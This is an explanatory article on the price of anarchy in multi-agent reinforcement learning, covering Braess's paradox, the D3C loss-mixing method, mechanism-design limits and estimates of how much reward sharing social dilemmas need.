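# Learning incentives by minimising the price of anarchy in multi-agent reinforcement learning

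## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory that measures how much a group loses when each member acts in its own interest. It is the total cost that results from this behaviour divided by the lowest total cost the group could reach with perfect coordination. The ratio is 1 when self-interest causes no loss and 2 when it doubles the total cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, introduced the ratio to measure how much the internet loses because nobody directs its traffic.

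The same question arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once from rewards, by trial and error. A designer normally fixes each agent's reward in advance. When the rewards conflict, the agents can each learn well and still settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them. Some researchers therefore adjust the rewards repeatedly, estimating the price of anarchy each time, until the ratio is close to 1. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), written mostly at DeepMind, turned this idea into a learning algorithm.

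### Games, losses and equilibria

A game is any situation in which several agents each choose a strategy and each agent's result depends on all their choices. A strategy can be a single action, such as taking a certain road, or a rule for picking actions at random. An agent's loss is the number it tries to minimise, such as its minutes in traffic. Reinforcement learning more often uses rewards, and a loss is a reward with the sign reversed.

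A joint strategy x lists what every agent does, and fᵢ(x) is agent i's loss when the agents play x. The total loss is the sum of all agents' losses. The social optimum is the joint strategy with the lowest total loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, writes the condition as an inequality. For every agent i and every alternative strategy xᵢ′ open to it,

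fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. The inequality concerns one agent moving while the rest stay put, so an equilibrium can survive even when two agents moving together would both do better.

That gap defines a social dilemma, a game in which each agent's best choice for itself leads to a worse outcome for all. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case, two suspects each decide whether to testify against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept silent.

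### The worst equilibrium over the optimum

With total loss as the yardstick, the price of anarchy is

ρ = (highest total loss at any Nash equilibrium) / (lowest total loss at any joint strategy).

Losses have to be positive for the ratio to make sense. Since an equilibrium is itself a joint strategy, ρ cannot fall below 1.

Computer scientists already had ratios of this kind for other limitations. One compares an algorithm that lacks information about the future with one that has it, and another compares a fast approximate algorithm with an exact one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted an equivalent for a lack of coordination, and at first called it the "coordination ratio". The journal version of their paper, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009), uses the current name.

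The simplest example in the 1999 paper has two agents, each with one unit of traffic to send, and two identical links. If both agents choose a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busier link is therefore 1.5. A dispatcher would give each agent its own link, keeping the load at 1. The ratio of these two loads is 3/2, and the paper proves that it can never be higher on two identical links, however many agents share them.

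In this example, the busiest link determines an outcome's score. Gemp and colleagues mainly use the sum of losses, which does not depend on how the losses are distributed. For example, the total is 260 minutes whether four commuters each travel for 65 minutes, or one travels for 200 and the other three for 20 each.

In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues instead study the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost, which they call the price of stability. In one of their games, k players each choose between two links that cost 1 and k, and players who choose the same link split its cost. The price of anarchy is k because everyone using the expensive link is an equilibrium. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

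The best equilibrium is relevant when somebody can propose a solution that the agents then have no reason to leave. Agents that learn separately from random starting points have nobody to propose one, so the worst equilibrium is the safer measure for them. However, as Roughgarden points out, a bound on the price of anarchy is informative only if the players reach an equilibrium. They may fail to agree on one of several, or the equilibrium may be too hard to compute. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

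### Four drivers and a shortcut

Gemp and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a small road network. Four drivers travel from S to E, each through either A or B. The road from S to A takes 10 minutes for every car on it, and the road from A to E takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The road from S to B also takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, and the road from B to E takes 10 minutes for every car on it.

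Two drivers take each route, and each trip lasts 2 × 10 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the third car on the other route and would take 75 minutes, so the even split is an equilibrium. It is the only kind of equilibrium in which no driver randomises between routes. Its total travel time of 260 minutes is also the lowest possible, so ρ = 1.

Now the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver can go from S to A, cross to B and continue to E, using both of the roads that slow down with traffic and neither of the 45-minute ones. Suppose the drivers discover this one after another:

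| Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes on the shortcut | Minutes for the other drivers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 260 |
| 1 | 50 | 65, 75, 75 | 265 |
| 2 | 60 | 75, 75 | 270 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 295 |
| 4 | 80 | – | 320 |

Every switch shortens the trip of the driver who makes it but raises the total travel time. The first driver's trip drops from 65 minutes to 50, and the last driver's from 85 to 80. The driver who switches saves 15 minutes in each of the first two switches and 5 in each of the last two, while the other drivers together lose 20 or 30. The first switch, for example, puts a third car on the road from S to A, which adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already there.

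Once all four drivers use the shortcut, none of them gains by giving it up. A driver who stayed on the road from A to E would spend 40 minutes reaching A and another 45 getting to E, which makes 85 minutes against 80. Going through B alone gives the same 85. In fact the shortcut is the better choice whatever the other drivers do, since a road that costs 10 minutes per car can never take more than 40 minutes with four cars, and the alternative always takes 45. Everyone on the shortcut is therefore the only equilibrium. The social optimum is still the old even split, with the new road open and empty, so

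ρ = 320 / 260 ≈ 1.23.

The extra road has made every driver 15 minutes slower. This effect is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) likens its structure to that of the prisoner's dilemma, where players would also do better if they could hold one another to a less selfish choice. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations of the paradox on real roads in New York, Boston and Seoul.

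### Why better learning does not help

Learning agents can reach a bad result even when training works, so more data or a stronger optimiser may not fix it. With a stronger optimiser, the drivers in the traffic network would still end up with 80-minute journeys, only after less training.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, illustrates this with an even smaller network. One unit of traffic can use a road that always costs 1 or a road whose cost equals the fraction of traffic on it. The second road never costs more than the first, so everybody takes it and incurs a cost of 1. A planner would send half the traffic down each road, for an average cost of 0.75. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's is therefore 4/3. Better optimisation doesn't lower it, because no agent can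 do better at equilibrium by changing only its own choice. Lowering it requires changing the rewards or letting a central party make the decisions.

An experiment with language models suggests that helping each agent make better decisions for itself can leave the group worse off. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played 40 rounds on a network of the same shape as the four drivers'. At equilibrium the shortcut raises each agent's cost from 300 to 360. The researchers varied how they described past rounds to the agents. When each agent saw a full transcript of everyone's routes and its own payoffs, an average of only 4.7 of the 18 took the shortcut. When each agent saw a short summary of its own routes and how much it could have saved by choosing differently,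 the average was 17.7. In an earlier laboratory study with human subjects, it was 14.8. The information that best helped each agent choose well thus brought the group close to the equilibrium, where everyone's cost is higher than without the shortcut. The result with full transcripts also supports Roughgarden's caution, since a ratio computed at equilibrium describes those agents poorly.

In opponent shaping, a more ambitious approach, an agent predicts how its behaviour will change the other agents' next learning updates, and chooses its behaviour partly for that effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners end up betraying each other every round, while learners using LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) can learn to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to an extra term in the gradient, the direction in which a learner adjusts its strategy. The term credits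 an agent for what its opponent will learn, and so rewards reciprocity.

To show that this cannot be a general cure, Gemp and colleagues constructed a two-agent game named Nash Paradox. Each agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the losses are

f₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)

f₂(x₁, x₂) = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Agent 1 controls only x₁, which appears in its own loss only as x₁². Its best choice is 0, whatever agent 2 does. The same holds for agent 2, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0), and there each agent has a loss of 1/κ. Had both chosen √(1 − κ), each would have had a loss of 2 − κ, the lowest that the pair can reach. With κ = 0.1 that is 1.9 each, against 10 each at equilibrium. For any κ below about 0.618 the equilibrium is the worst of all possible outcomes for the pair.

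The paper gives the price of anarchy of this game as 1/κ, but its losses imply 1/(κ(2 − κ)). At κ = 0.1, this is 5.26 instead of 10. The argument still holds with the corrected formula, because both expressions grow without limit as κ approaches 0.

Suppose the two agents start at the optimum and learn by gradient descent, each repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers its own loss fastest. The slope of f₁ with respect to x₁ is 2x₁, so agent 1 keeps shrinking x₁. Each step lowers agent 1's loss but raises agent 2's by more. Because both agents do this at once, each agent's loss rises from 1.9 to 10 when κ = 0.1.

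Foresight changes nothing here. If learning steps have size η, agent 1 can predict that agent 2 will move from x₂ to (1 − 2η)x₂. Putting the prediction into its own loss gives

x₁² + 1/((1 − 2η)²x₂² + κ),

and the slope with respect to x₁ is still 2x₁. Shaping works through the mixed derivative ∂²f₂/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which agent 1's choice alters the slope that agent 2 follows. In this game each loss is one term in x₁ plus another in x₂, so every mixed derivative is zero and agent 1 has nothing to pull on. LOLA and two related methods, LookAhead and Stable Opponent Shaping, all end at (0, 0). Looking further ahead does not help either: an agent that knew for certain where the other would finish would still do best to choose 0. "The fault lies in the game, not the learning", the paper concludes.

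Nash Paradox is an extreme case, and it does not contradict LOLA's success. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can respond to the other player's last move, so each agent can reward or punish the other, whereas a strategy in Nash Paradox is a single number and cannot respond to anything. But a designer cannot count on agents being able to reward or punish each other in every environment.

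Changing the losses does work. If each agent minimises the average of f₁ and f₂ instead of its own loss, x₁ appears in agent 1's objective through both x₁² and 1/(x₁² + κ). Agent 1's best choice becomes √(1 − κ), again whatever agent 2 does. Plain gradient descent then leads both agents to the social optimum from any starting point except exactly 0. The losses can also be divided in many other ways, which can be described by a mixing matrix, a table of how much of each agent's loss every agent bears.

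## Stating incentive design as a minimisation problem

To choose among the possible ways of dividing the losses, Gemp and colleagues set up a minimisation problem. Let f be the list of the agents' original losses, and let f′ be a modified list from which the agents learn instead. The task is to find the f′ that minimises

ρ(f′) + ν D(f, f′)

while keeping the total loss the same at every joint strategy x:

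f′₁(x) + … + f′ₙ(x) = f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x).

The first term is the price of anarchy of the modified game. D is a penalty that grows as the modified losses move away from the originals, and ν sets its weight. When ν = 0, only the price of anarchy is minimised, while a very large ν makes the agents keep their original losses.

Without the condition on the total, a designer could lower ρ while helping nobody. If the designer sets every driver's loss in the traffic network to 1, whatever the route, then every joint strategy is an equilibrium with a total loss of 4. This gives ρ = 1, but the drivers may still all take the shortcut. Adding 100 minutes to every driver's loss also lowers ρ, from 320/260 ≈ 1.23 to 720/660 ≈ 1.09, without changing anyone's choice of route.

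Keeping the total fixed rules out both tricks. The lowest total loss is then the same in the modified game as in the original, so the denominator of ρ cannot change. The numerator is the original total loss at the worst equilibrium of the modified game, so it can fall only if the agents behave better there, as measured by their original losses.

### Mixing the losses

A mixing matrix A meets this condition automatically. Row i lists how agent i's loss is split among all the agents, with entries that are non-negative and sum to 1. Agent j's modified loss adds up the pieces that land on it:

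f^A_j = A₁ⱼ f₁ + A₂ⱼ f₂ + … + Aₙⱼ fₙ.

In matrix notation this is f^A = Aᵀf, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Because each row of A sums to 1, redistributing the losses leaves their total unchanged. The columns need not sum to 1. In one three-agent example, agent 1 bears 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of agent 2's and 0.5 of agent 3's, a total of 1.7 shares, which leaves 1.3 for the other two agents. Gemp and colleagues rule out negative entries because these would let one agent benefit from another's harm.

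Mixing of this kind is older than D3C. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gave each player a fraction of its own payoff plus a fraction of the group's total, scaled so that the sum did not change. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, also learned from mixed rewards. Its developers raised a "team spirit" parameter by hand from 0.3 to 1 during training. According to Gemp and colleagues, this lowered each agent's weight on its own reward from 0.76 to 0.2, an equal split among five. D3C learns the mixing weights instead of using a schedule set by hand.

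Gemp and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, as the penalty. Each row of A has the form of a probability distribution, and the penalty compares it with the row of an entirely selfish agent, which has a 1 in the agent's own position and 0 elsewhere. The divergence then reduces to −ln Aᵢᵢ, so it depends only on how much of its loss agent i keeps, not on who receives the rest. It is 0 when the agent keeps its whole loss, 0.11 when it keeps nine tenths and 0.69 when it keeps half, and it grows without limit as the kept share approaches 0.

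### An example with two agents

Take two agents with the losses

ℓ₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²

ℓ₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)².

This is the two-player case of a prisoner's dilemma from the D3C experiments. The number xᵢ measures how far agent i cooperates, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Agent 1's loss is x₁² + (x₂ − 1)², where the first term comes from its own cooperation and the second from the cooperation that agent 2 withholds. Agent 1 controls only x₁, so it chooses 0, and agent 2 does the same. Each then has a loss of 1, for a total of 2. The total is lowest when both choose 1/2, which gives each agent a loss of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, for a total of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 2/1 = 2.

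Now let each agent keep a share a of its own loss and pass the remaining 1 − a to the other. Agent 1 minimises aℓ₁ + (1 − a)ℓ₂, in which the terms containing x₁ are

ax₁² + (1 − a)(x₁ − 1)².

Their derivative is 2ax₁ + 2(1 − a)(x₁ − 1), which simplifies to 2x₁ − 2(1 − a). It is zero at x₁ = 1 − a, whatever agent 2 does, and by symmetry agent 2 also chooses 1 − a. Each agent's original loss at this equilibrium is (1 − a)² + a². The lowest possible total is 1, so

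ρ(a) = 2(a² + (1 − a)²),

with slope 4a − 4(1 − a) = 8a − 4.

| Kept share a | Cooperation at equilibrium | Original loss of each agent | ρ(a) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |

Reducing a from 1 to 0.9 lowers ρ by 0.36, whereas reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers ρ by only 0.04. Agents can also share too much. At a = 0, each agent cares only about the other's loss and cooperates fully, but both are as badly off as when they were selfish.

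The designer can use the slope to decide which way to adjust the incentives. Starting from a = 1 and subtracting a tenth of the slope each time, the designer reaches 0.6 after one step and 0.52 after two. These steps are easy to compute here because the equilibrium has a formula. In most environments nobody can write down how the equilibrium depends on the incentives, so D3C uses a local estimate of ρ.

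The penalty stops the sharing short of one half. Summed over both agents it is −2ν ln a, and the full objective is lowest at

a = (1 + √(1 + 4ν))/4.

With ν = 0.1, each agent keeps 0.546 of its loss and ρ is 1.008. With ν = 1, each keeps 0.81 and ρ is 1.38. The agents share nothing when ν is 2 or more. In the D3C experiments, ν was zero or at most 10⁻⁵, so the penalty had little or no influence on the results.

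So far both agents have shared equally. Suppose instead that agent 1 passes half its loss to agent 2, which passes nothing back. Agent 1 still chooses 0, while agent 2 now minimises ℓ₂ + ½ℓ₁ and chooses 1/3. Agent 1's original loss falls from 1 to 0.44, and agent 2's rises from 1 to 1.11. The total falls from 2 to 1.56, so ρ improves even though agent 2 is worse off.

This matters because in D3C each agent controls its own row, so it decides who bears its losses. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing and note that the receiving agent cannot refuse. They also tried the reverse, where each agent chooses whose losses to take on, but it made no significant progress on the prisoner's dilemma and they dropped it.

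### Four demands on a mechanism

Economists who design rules for self-interested participants call such a set of rules a mechanism. Gemp and colleagues list four properties that one would want from it:

- Efficiency: the participants end up at the best outcome for the group.
- Budget balance: the mechanism neither puts reward in nor takes any out.
- Willing participation, which economists call individual rationality: nobody would rather stay out.
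- Incentive compatibility: the behaviour that the mechanism counts on is an equilibrium.

They cite a theorem as showing that no mechanism can have all four properties, but the original result is narrower. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with one object and one buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation of it. A mechanism is efficient if it transfers the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and incentive compatible if honest reporting of valuations is an equilibrium. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within each range has positive probability density, no mechanism can be efficient and incentive compatible while leaving both sides willing to take part, unless an outsider adds money.

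When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the outsider has to contribute at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism transfers the object only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so some worthwhile trades never happen.

Earlier mechanisms each had a drawback. One by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet is efficient and needs no subsidy, but a participant may expect to lose by joining. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, agents report their preferences to a coordinator, who taxes them so that the group behaves optimally. Gemp and colleagues object that this mechanism then "burns" the payments, so part of the original waste remains.

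The theorem depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception: if the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 meets every requirement. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that money enters each person's utility as a simple added amount, and find that efficient trade is possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information. They also list proofs that trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

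The minimisation problem also assumes that the losses f are known, whereas the theorem depends on participants having private information. The theorem therefore applies to loss mixing only by analogy, unless agents can misreport their losses. Gemp and colleagues use the theorem to justify aiming to meet the four demands only approximately.

Budget balance is the only one of these properties they guarantee, by requiring rows to sum to 1. They pursue efficiency by minimising ρ. To make participation attractive, they start each agent with nearly all the weight on its own loss and penalise moving away from that, then check in experiments whether agents gain. Participation needs checking case by case because agent 2 in the one-sided example above would have done better outside the scheme. They prove incentive compatibility only under narrow conditions on the losses.

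### Why not give everyone the average loss?

Setting every entry of A to 1/n gives all agents the same objective, the average loss. If this loss has a single local minimum, then ρ = 1 and A does not need to be learned. In the two-agent example, this is a = 0.5. Gemp and colleagues call it the trivial solution and give two small games in which they consider it the wrong one.

In the first example, agent 1 has the loss x₁² and agent 2 has x₂² − 1.1x₁². If each minimises its own loss, both choose 0 and both losses are 0. The total loss is x₂² − 0.1x₁², which falls without limit as x₁ grows. Agents that minimise the average loss therefore drive agent 1's loss to infinity, because agent 2 gains slightly more than agent 1 loses. D3C stopped at a loss of 1.08 for agent 1 and −1.16 for agent 2. By then agent 1's weight on its own loss was about 1.1 times its weight on agent 2's, so changing x₁ no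 longer affected its mixed loss.

D3C protected agent 1 because it began with selfish agents and stopped early. The objective contributed little to this protection, since it also ranks outcomes by total loss. In this game ρ is not defined, because the total loss is negative and has no minimum.

The second game is an election between two parties with two candidates each. Candidates who attack a rival in their own party damage the party's chances, which creates a prisoner's dilemma within each party. The contest between the parties is zero-sum, and averaging all four candidates' losses would eliminate it. After 1,000 steps, D3C had assigned about 0.46 of each candidate's loss to that candidate, about 0.46 to their party colleague, and about 0.04 to each opponent, so the candidates had formed two teams that still competed.

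Averaging can also make learning harder. An agent that receives the group's average reward has difficulty telling which part of it came from its own actions, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, compares levels of reward sharing from fully individual to fully common. In its prisoner's dilemma, the mean return was 144 with individual rewards, 260 at the halfway point and 227 with a common reward. The halfway point also beat the common reward in Clean Up, where agents eat apples but must keep a river clean. In Gift Refinement, however, any reduction in sharing hurt, and cooperation required a fully common reward. A designer therefore cannot assume in advance that averaging is the best choice.

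Transfers may themselves be costly, which is another reason to limit them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) therefore looks for the smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma.

### Total loss or the worst-off agent's loss

The price of anarchy in the objective is utilitarian because it uses the sum of the agents' losses. An egalitarian version uses the highest individual loss instead. *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents* (2024) defines both. The egalitarian ratio divides the highest individual loss at the worst equilibrium by the lowest value that the highest individual loss can take under any joint strategy.

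When the two agents in the example share equally, their losses are equal and the two ratios agree. In the one-sided case, the total loss falls from 2 to 1.56, so the utilitarian ratio improves from 2 to 1.56. But the worst-off agent's original loss rises from 1 to 1.11, while the best achievable value is 0.5, so the egalitarian ratio worsens from 2 to 2.22.

Experiments also show that a high total reward can be distributed unequally. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tested several learning algorithms on social dilemmas. QMIX, which trains agents to maximise their total reward, achieved a high total but left large inequalities between the agents.

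Gemp and colleagues also derive a bound for the egalitarian ratio, but it is harder to interpret than the utilitarian one because mixing preserves the sum of the losses but not the highest loss. In the earlier group of one 200-minute commuter and three 20-minute commuters, averaging gives each a mixed loss of 65, yet the first commuter still travels for 200 minutes. A low egalitarian ratio for the mixed losses therefore means a better outcome for the worst-off agent only if the agents actually compensate one another, for instance with money. If the mixed losses serve only as a training signal, the designer has to check the original losses separately.

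### Ratio or difference

A ratio also depends on the zero point of the losses. Adding 1 to each loss in the two-agent example gives neither agent a reason to act differently and leaves the social optimum unchanged, but it lowers ρ from 2/1 to (2 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 4/3. Subtracting 0.45 from each loss instead raises ρ to 1.1/0.1 = 11. Gemp and colleagues conclude that the ratio is a "somewhat arbitrary and non-robust choice".

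The condition on the total prevents the method from exploiting this during optimisation, but the zero point of the initial losses still affects which incentives the objective favours, and in reinforcement learning that zero point is often a matter of convention. Adding 1 to each loss leaves the game strategically the same but changes the slope of ρ(a) to (8a − 4)/3. A designer who follows the gradient then moves a third as fast, and the penalty has three times as much weight relative to the price of anarchy. With ν = 0.1, each agent would keep 0.62 of its loss instead of 0.546.

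The distortion is greatest when the optimal cost is close to zero. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) contains a game for four travellers in which the optimum costs 0 and one equilibrium costs 3. Adding a fixed cost ε to every action of every traveller leaves their incentives unchanged and makes the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost (3 + 4ε)/(4ε), which is 1.75 for ε = 1 and 76 for ε = 0.01.

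Gemp returned to the problem four years after the published version of D3C. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources that become more costly as more agents use them. If a resource with x users costs ax + b, and neither a nor b is negative, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. But b can be negative even if the cost is positive whenever anyone uses the resource. For example, a machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 for each later one, because of a setup period, has the cost 2x − 1. The paper proves that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when such costs are allowed, even with two agents who have two strategies each.

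An alternative to the ratio is to subtract the lowest total loss from the total loss at the worst equilibrium. In the two-agent example, this difference is (2a − 1)², and adding an offset to the losses does not change it. Its slope is again 8a − 4, so the same kept share is best. Unlike the ratio, the difference depends on the unit of measurement, so a difference of 60 in minutes becomes 1 in hours. Neither an offset nor a change of unit affects the selfishness level of Apt and Schäfer, which measures how large a share of the group's total each player must receive before a social optimum becomes an equilibrium.

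Piliouras and colleagues propose measuring the difference from another baseline, the lowest cost an agent can guarantee itself even if all the others try to harm it. If the two agents in the example must choose numbers between 0 and 1, that guaranteed cost is 1 for each. The selfish equilibrium gives them the same cost, and the social optimum lowers it by 0.5.

They also question the focus on the worst equilibrium. They prove that, in standard examples that reach the 5/2 limit, the worst equilibrium is unstable and almost no starting point leads to it under a broad class of smooth learning rules. A designer who minimises the price of anarchy could therefore spend effort removing an outcome that learning agents would avoid anyway. This objection does not apply to the two-agent example, which has only one equilibrium, and gradient descent leads straight to it.

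For D3C's learning rule, Gemp and colleagues in the end replaced the ratio with a version based on differences, which also accepts negative losses.

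## How much reward sharing is needed and which outcomes it can reach

In the two-agent example, every reduction in the share of its own reward that each agent keeps, from 1 down to 1/2, lowers the price of anarchy. But in the road network with the shortcut, a little sharing has no effect, and agents must split rewards almost equally to reach the optimum.

### Two thresholds for the four drivers

Suppose that each driver keeps a share a of its own travel time and passes the rest to the other three in equal parts. Each driver then also bears (1 − a)/3 of every other driver's time. Take a driver who has reached A and can either stay on the road to E or cross to B, and let k be the number of other drivers on the road from B to E. Crossing replaces a 45-minute road with one that takes 10(k + 1) minutes, so it saves the driver 35 − 10k minutes. It also delays each of the k others by 10 minutes.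 The driver prefers the shortcut if

a(35 − 10k) > 10k(1 − a)/3.

If the other three drivers all take the shortcut, k is 3 and the condition becomes 5a > 10(1 − a), which holds when a is above 2/3. Below 2/3, a driver would rather leave the shortcut, so everyone taking it is not an equilibrium. In the even split, two drivers go through B, so k is 2 for a driver at A. The condition becomes 15a > 20(1 − a)/3, which holds when a is above 4/13, or about 0.31. The even split is therefore an equilibrium only if each driver keeps at most 4/13 of its own time.

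Between the two thresholds, two drivers take the shortcut and one takes each of the older routes. These are the equilibria in which no driver randomises:

| Kept share a | Drivers on the shortcut | Total minutes | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | 4 | 320 | 1.23 |
| Between 4/13 and 2/3 | 2 | 270 | 1.04 |
| Between 1/4 and 4/13 | 0 | 260 | 1 |

Most of the improvement comes at the first threshold. Once the drivers pass on slightly more than a third of their travel time, the excess over the optimum drops from 60 minutes to 10. To remove the last 10 minutes, they have to pass on at least 9/13, close to the 3/4 they would pass on in a fully equal split.

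In the top row, the shortcut is each driver's best choice whatever the others do as long as a is above 2/3, so ρ stays at 1.23 and its slope is zero. A designer who starts with selfish drivers and follows the slope of ρ therefore gets no indication that sharing would help. In the two-agent example, by contrast, the slope is steepest at the selfish starting point.

Sharing also does not determine which driver takes which route. Even if all four minimise the average travel time, there is an equilibrium in which each driver picks each older route with probability 5/12 and the shortcut with probability 1/6. No driver can lower the average by changing only their own choice, but by chance they sometimes crowd onto the same road, and the expected total travel time is 278 minutes.

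### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure how much reward sharing a game needs by its self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level uses a weaker condition, requiring only that a social optimum be an equilibrium.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives the other agent 3, and an agent that defects gives itself 1. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, defecting is worth s to an agent and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s). These are equal at s = 3/4, so both agents cooperate when s is below 3/4. For Chicken and Stag Hunt, two other standard dilemmas, Willis and colleagues find a threshold of 2/3.

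The level can fall quickly as the group grows. Suppose that an agent's cooperation is worth c in total, spread evenly over the n − 1 others, and that defecting is worth d to the agent itself. Each agent receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other agent's reward, so cooperating is worth c(1 − s)/(n − 1) to it, against sd for defecting. The level is therefore

c / (c + d(n − 1)).

With c = 3 and d = 1, this is 3/5 for three agents, 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred.

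Targeted sharing can prevent this decline. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, that neighbour can pass a quarter of its reward back to the agent and nothing to anyone else. Every agent then keeps 3/4 of its reward, however large the group. In an intermediate case, every agent affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance around a circle. Each agent then shares only with its two nearest neighbours, and the proportion it keeps settles at 3/7 as the group grows.

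Willis and colleagues find the best unequal arrangement with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It maximises the smallest kept share, subject to each row of the mixing matrix summing to 1 and each agent doing at least as well by cooperating as by not cooperating in every situation. With n agents there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such situations. Solving the program on a laptop took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, and each additional agent roughly tripled the time. In an irregular three-agent game, the kept share was 0.487, compared with 0.364 under equal sharing.

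These levels are generous partly because the agents have only two actions, so an agent cannot cooperate slightly less. In the two-agent example, where cooperation can take any value from 0 to 1, the agents reach the optimum under equal sharing only if each keeps exactly 1/2. At any optimum in the interior of the range, a tiny change in one agent's action leaves the total loss unchanged, so any amount the agent saves is added to the others' losses. The agent will make the change unless it gives the others' losses the same weight as its own, which means keeping 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

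Willis and colleagues also argue that D3C may miss the optimum because it trades off the group's loss against the size of the transfers. That is true of the objective, but it can hardly explain the experimental results, where the penalty on transfers was negligible. Their stronger objection is that agents may fail to coordinate even when the price of anarchy is 1. For example, if two agents each get 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, the price of anarchy is 1 if neither randomises, but they may still fail to match.

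Equal sharing cannot solve this kind of problem when the agents are interchangeable. In a three-agent game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. If each agent keeps 3/5 of its own reward and shares the rest equally, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, but an agent has no way to know whether it should be one of them. If the group names the defector in advance, an unequal sharing matrix in which each agent keeps only 3/11 of its own reward can make each agent's assigned action its best choice.

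### Estimating the level by training

A Markov game lasts many steps, and the agents' actions change the state of the environment. Such games usually have far too many strategies to list, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the self-interest level by training agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

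Training starts with a single agent and adds others one at a time, each pursuing only its own reward. The researchers then lower the share of its own reward that each agent keeps in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They start from selfish behaviour because agents that abandon it probably no longer have a stable selfish outcome to return to. The estimate is the largest kept share at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured.

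"Learning incentives by minimising the price of anarchy in multi-agent reinforcement learning" applies its method to three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that regrow only if at least one apple remains. The mean total reward was 295 when each agent kept 0.33 of its reward and 540 when it kept 0.29, which puts the required level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, which also has seven agents, the total was 4,173 at a kept share of 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, so the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. If rewards were split equally, each agent would keep 1/7, or 0.14. An agent that keeps 0.29 still values its own apple two and a half times as much as an apple that another agent eats.

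These estimates are rough because they rest on five training runs for each environment, and the one for Clean Up also depends on the statistical cutoff. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25 had a p-value of 0.06, which is significant at the researchers' cutoff of 0.1. At the more common cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, the best total for seven agents was below what a single agent achieved alone, so "cooperation" there means the best outcome these learners could find together.

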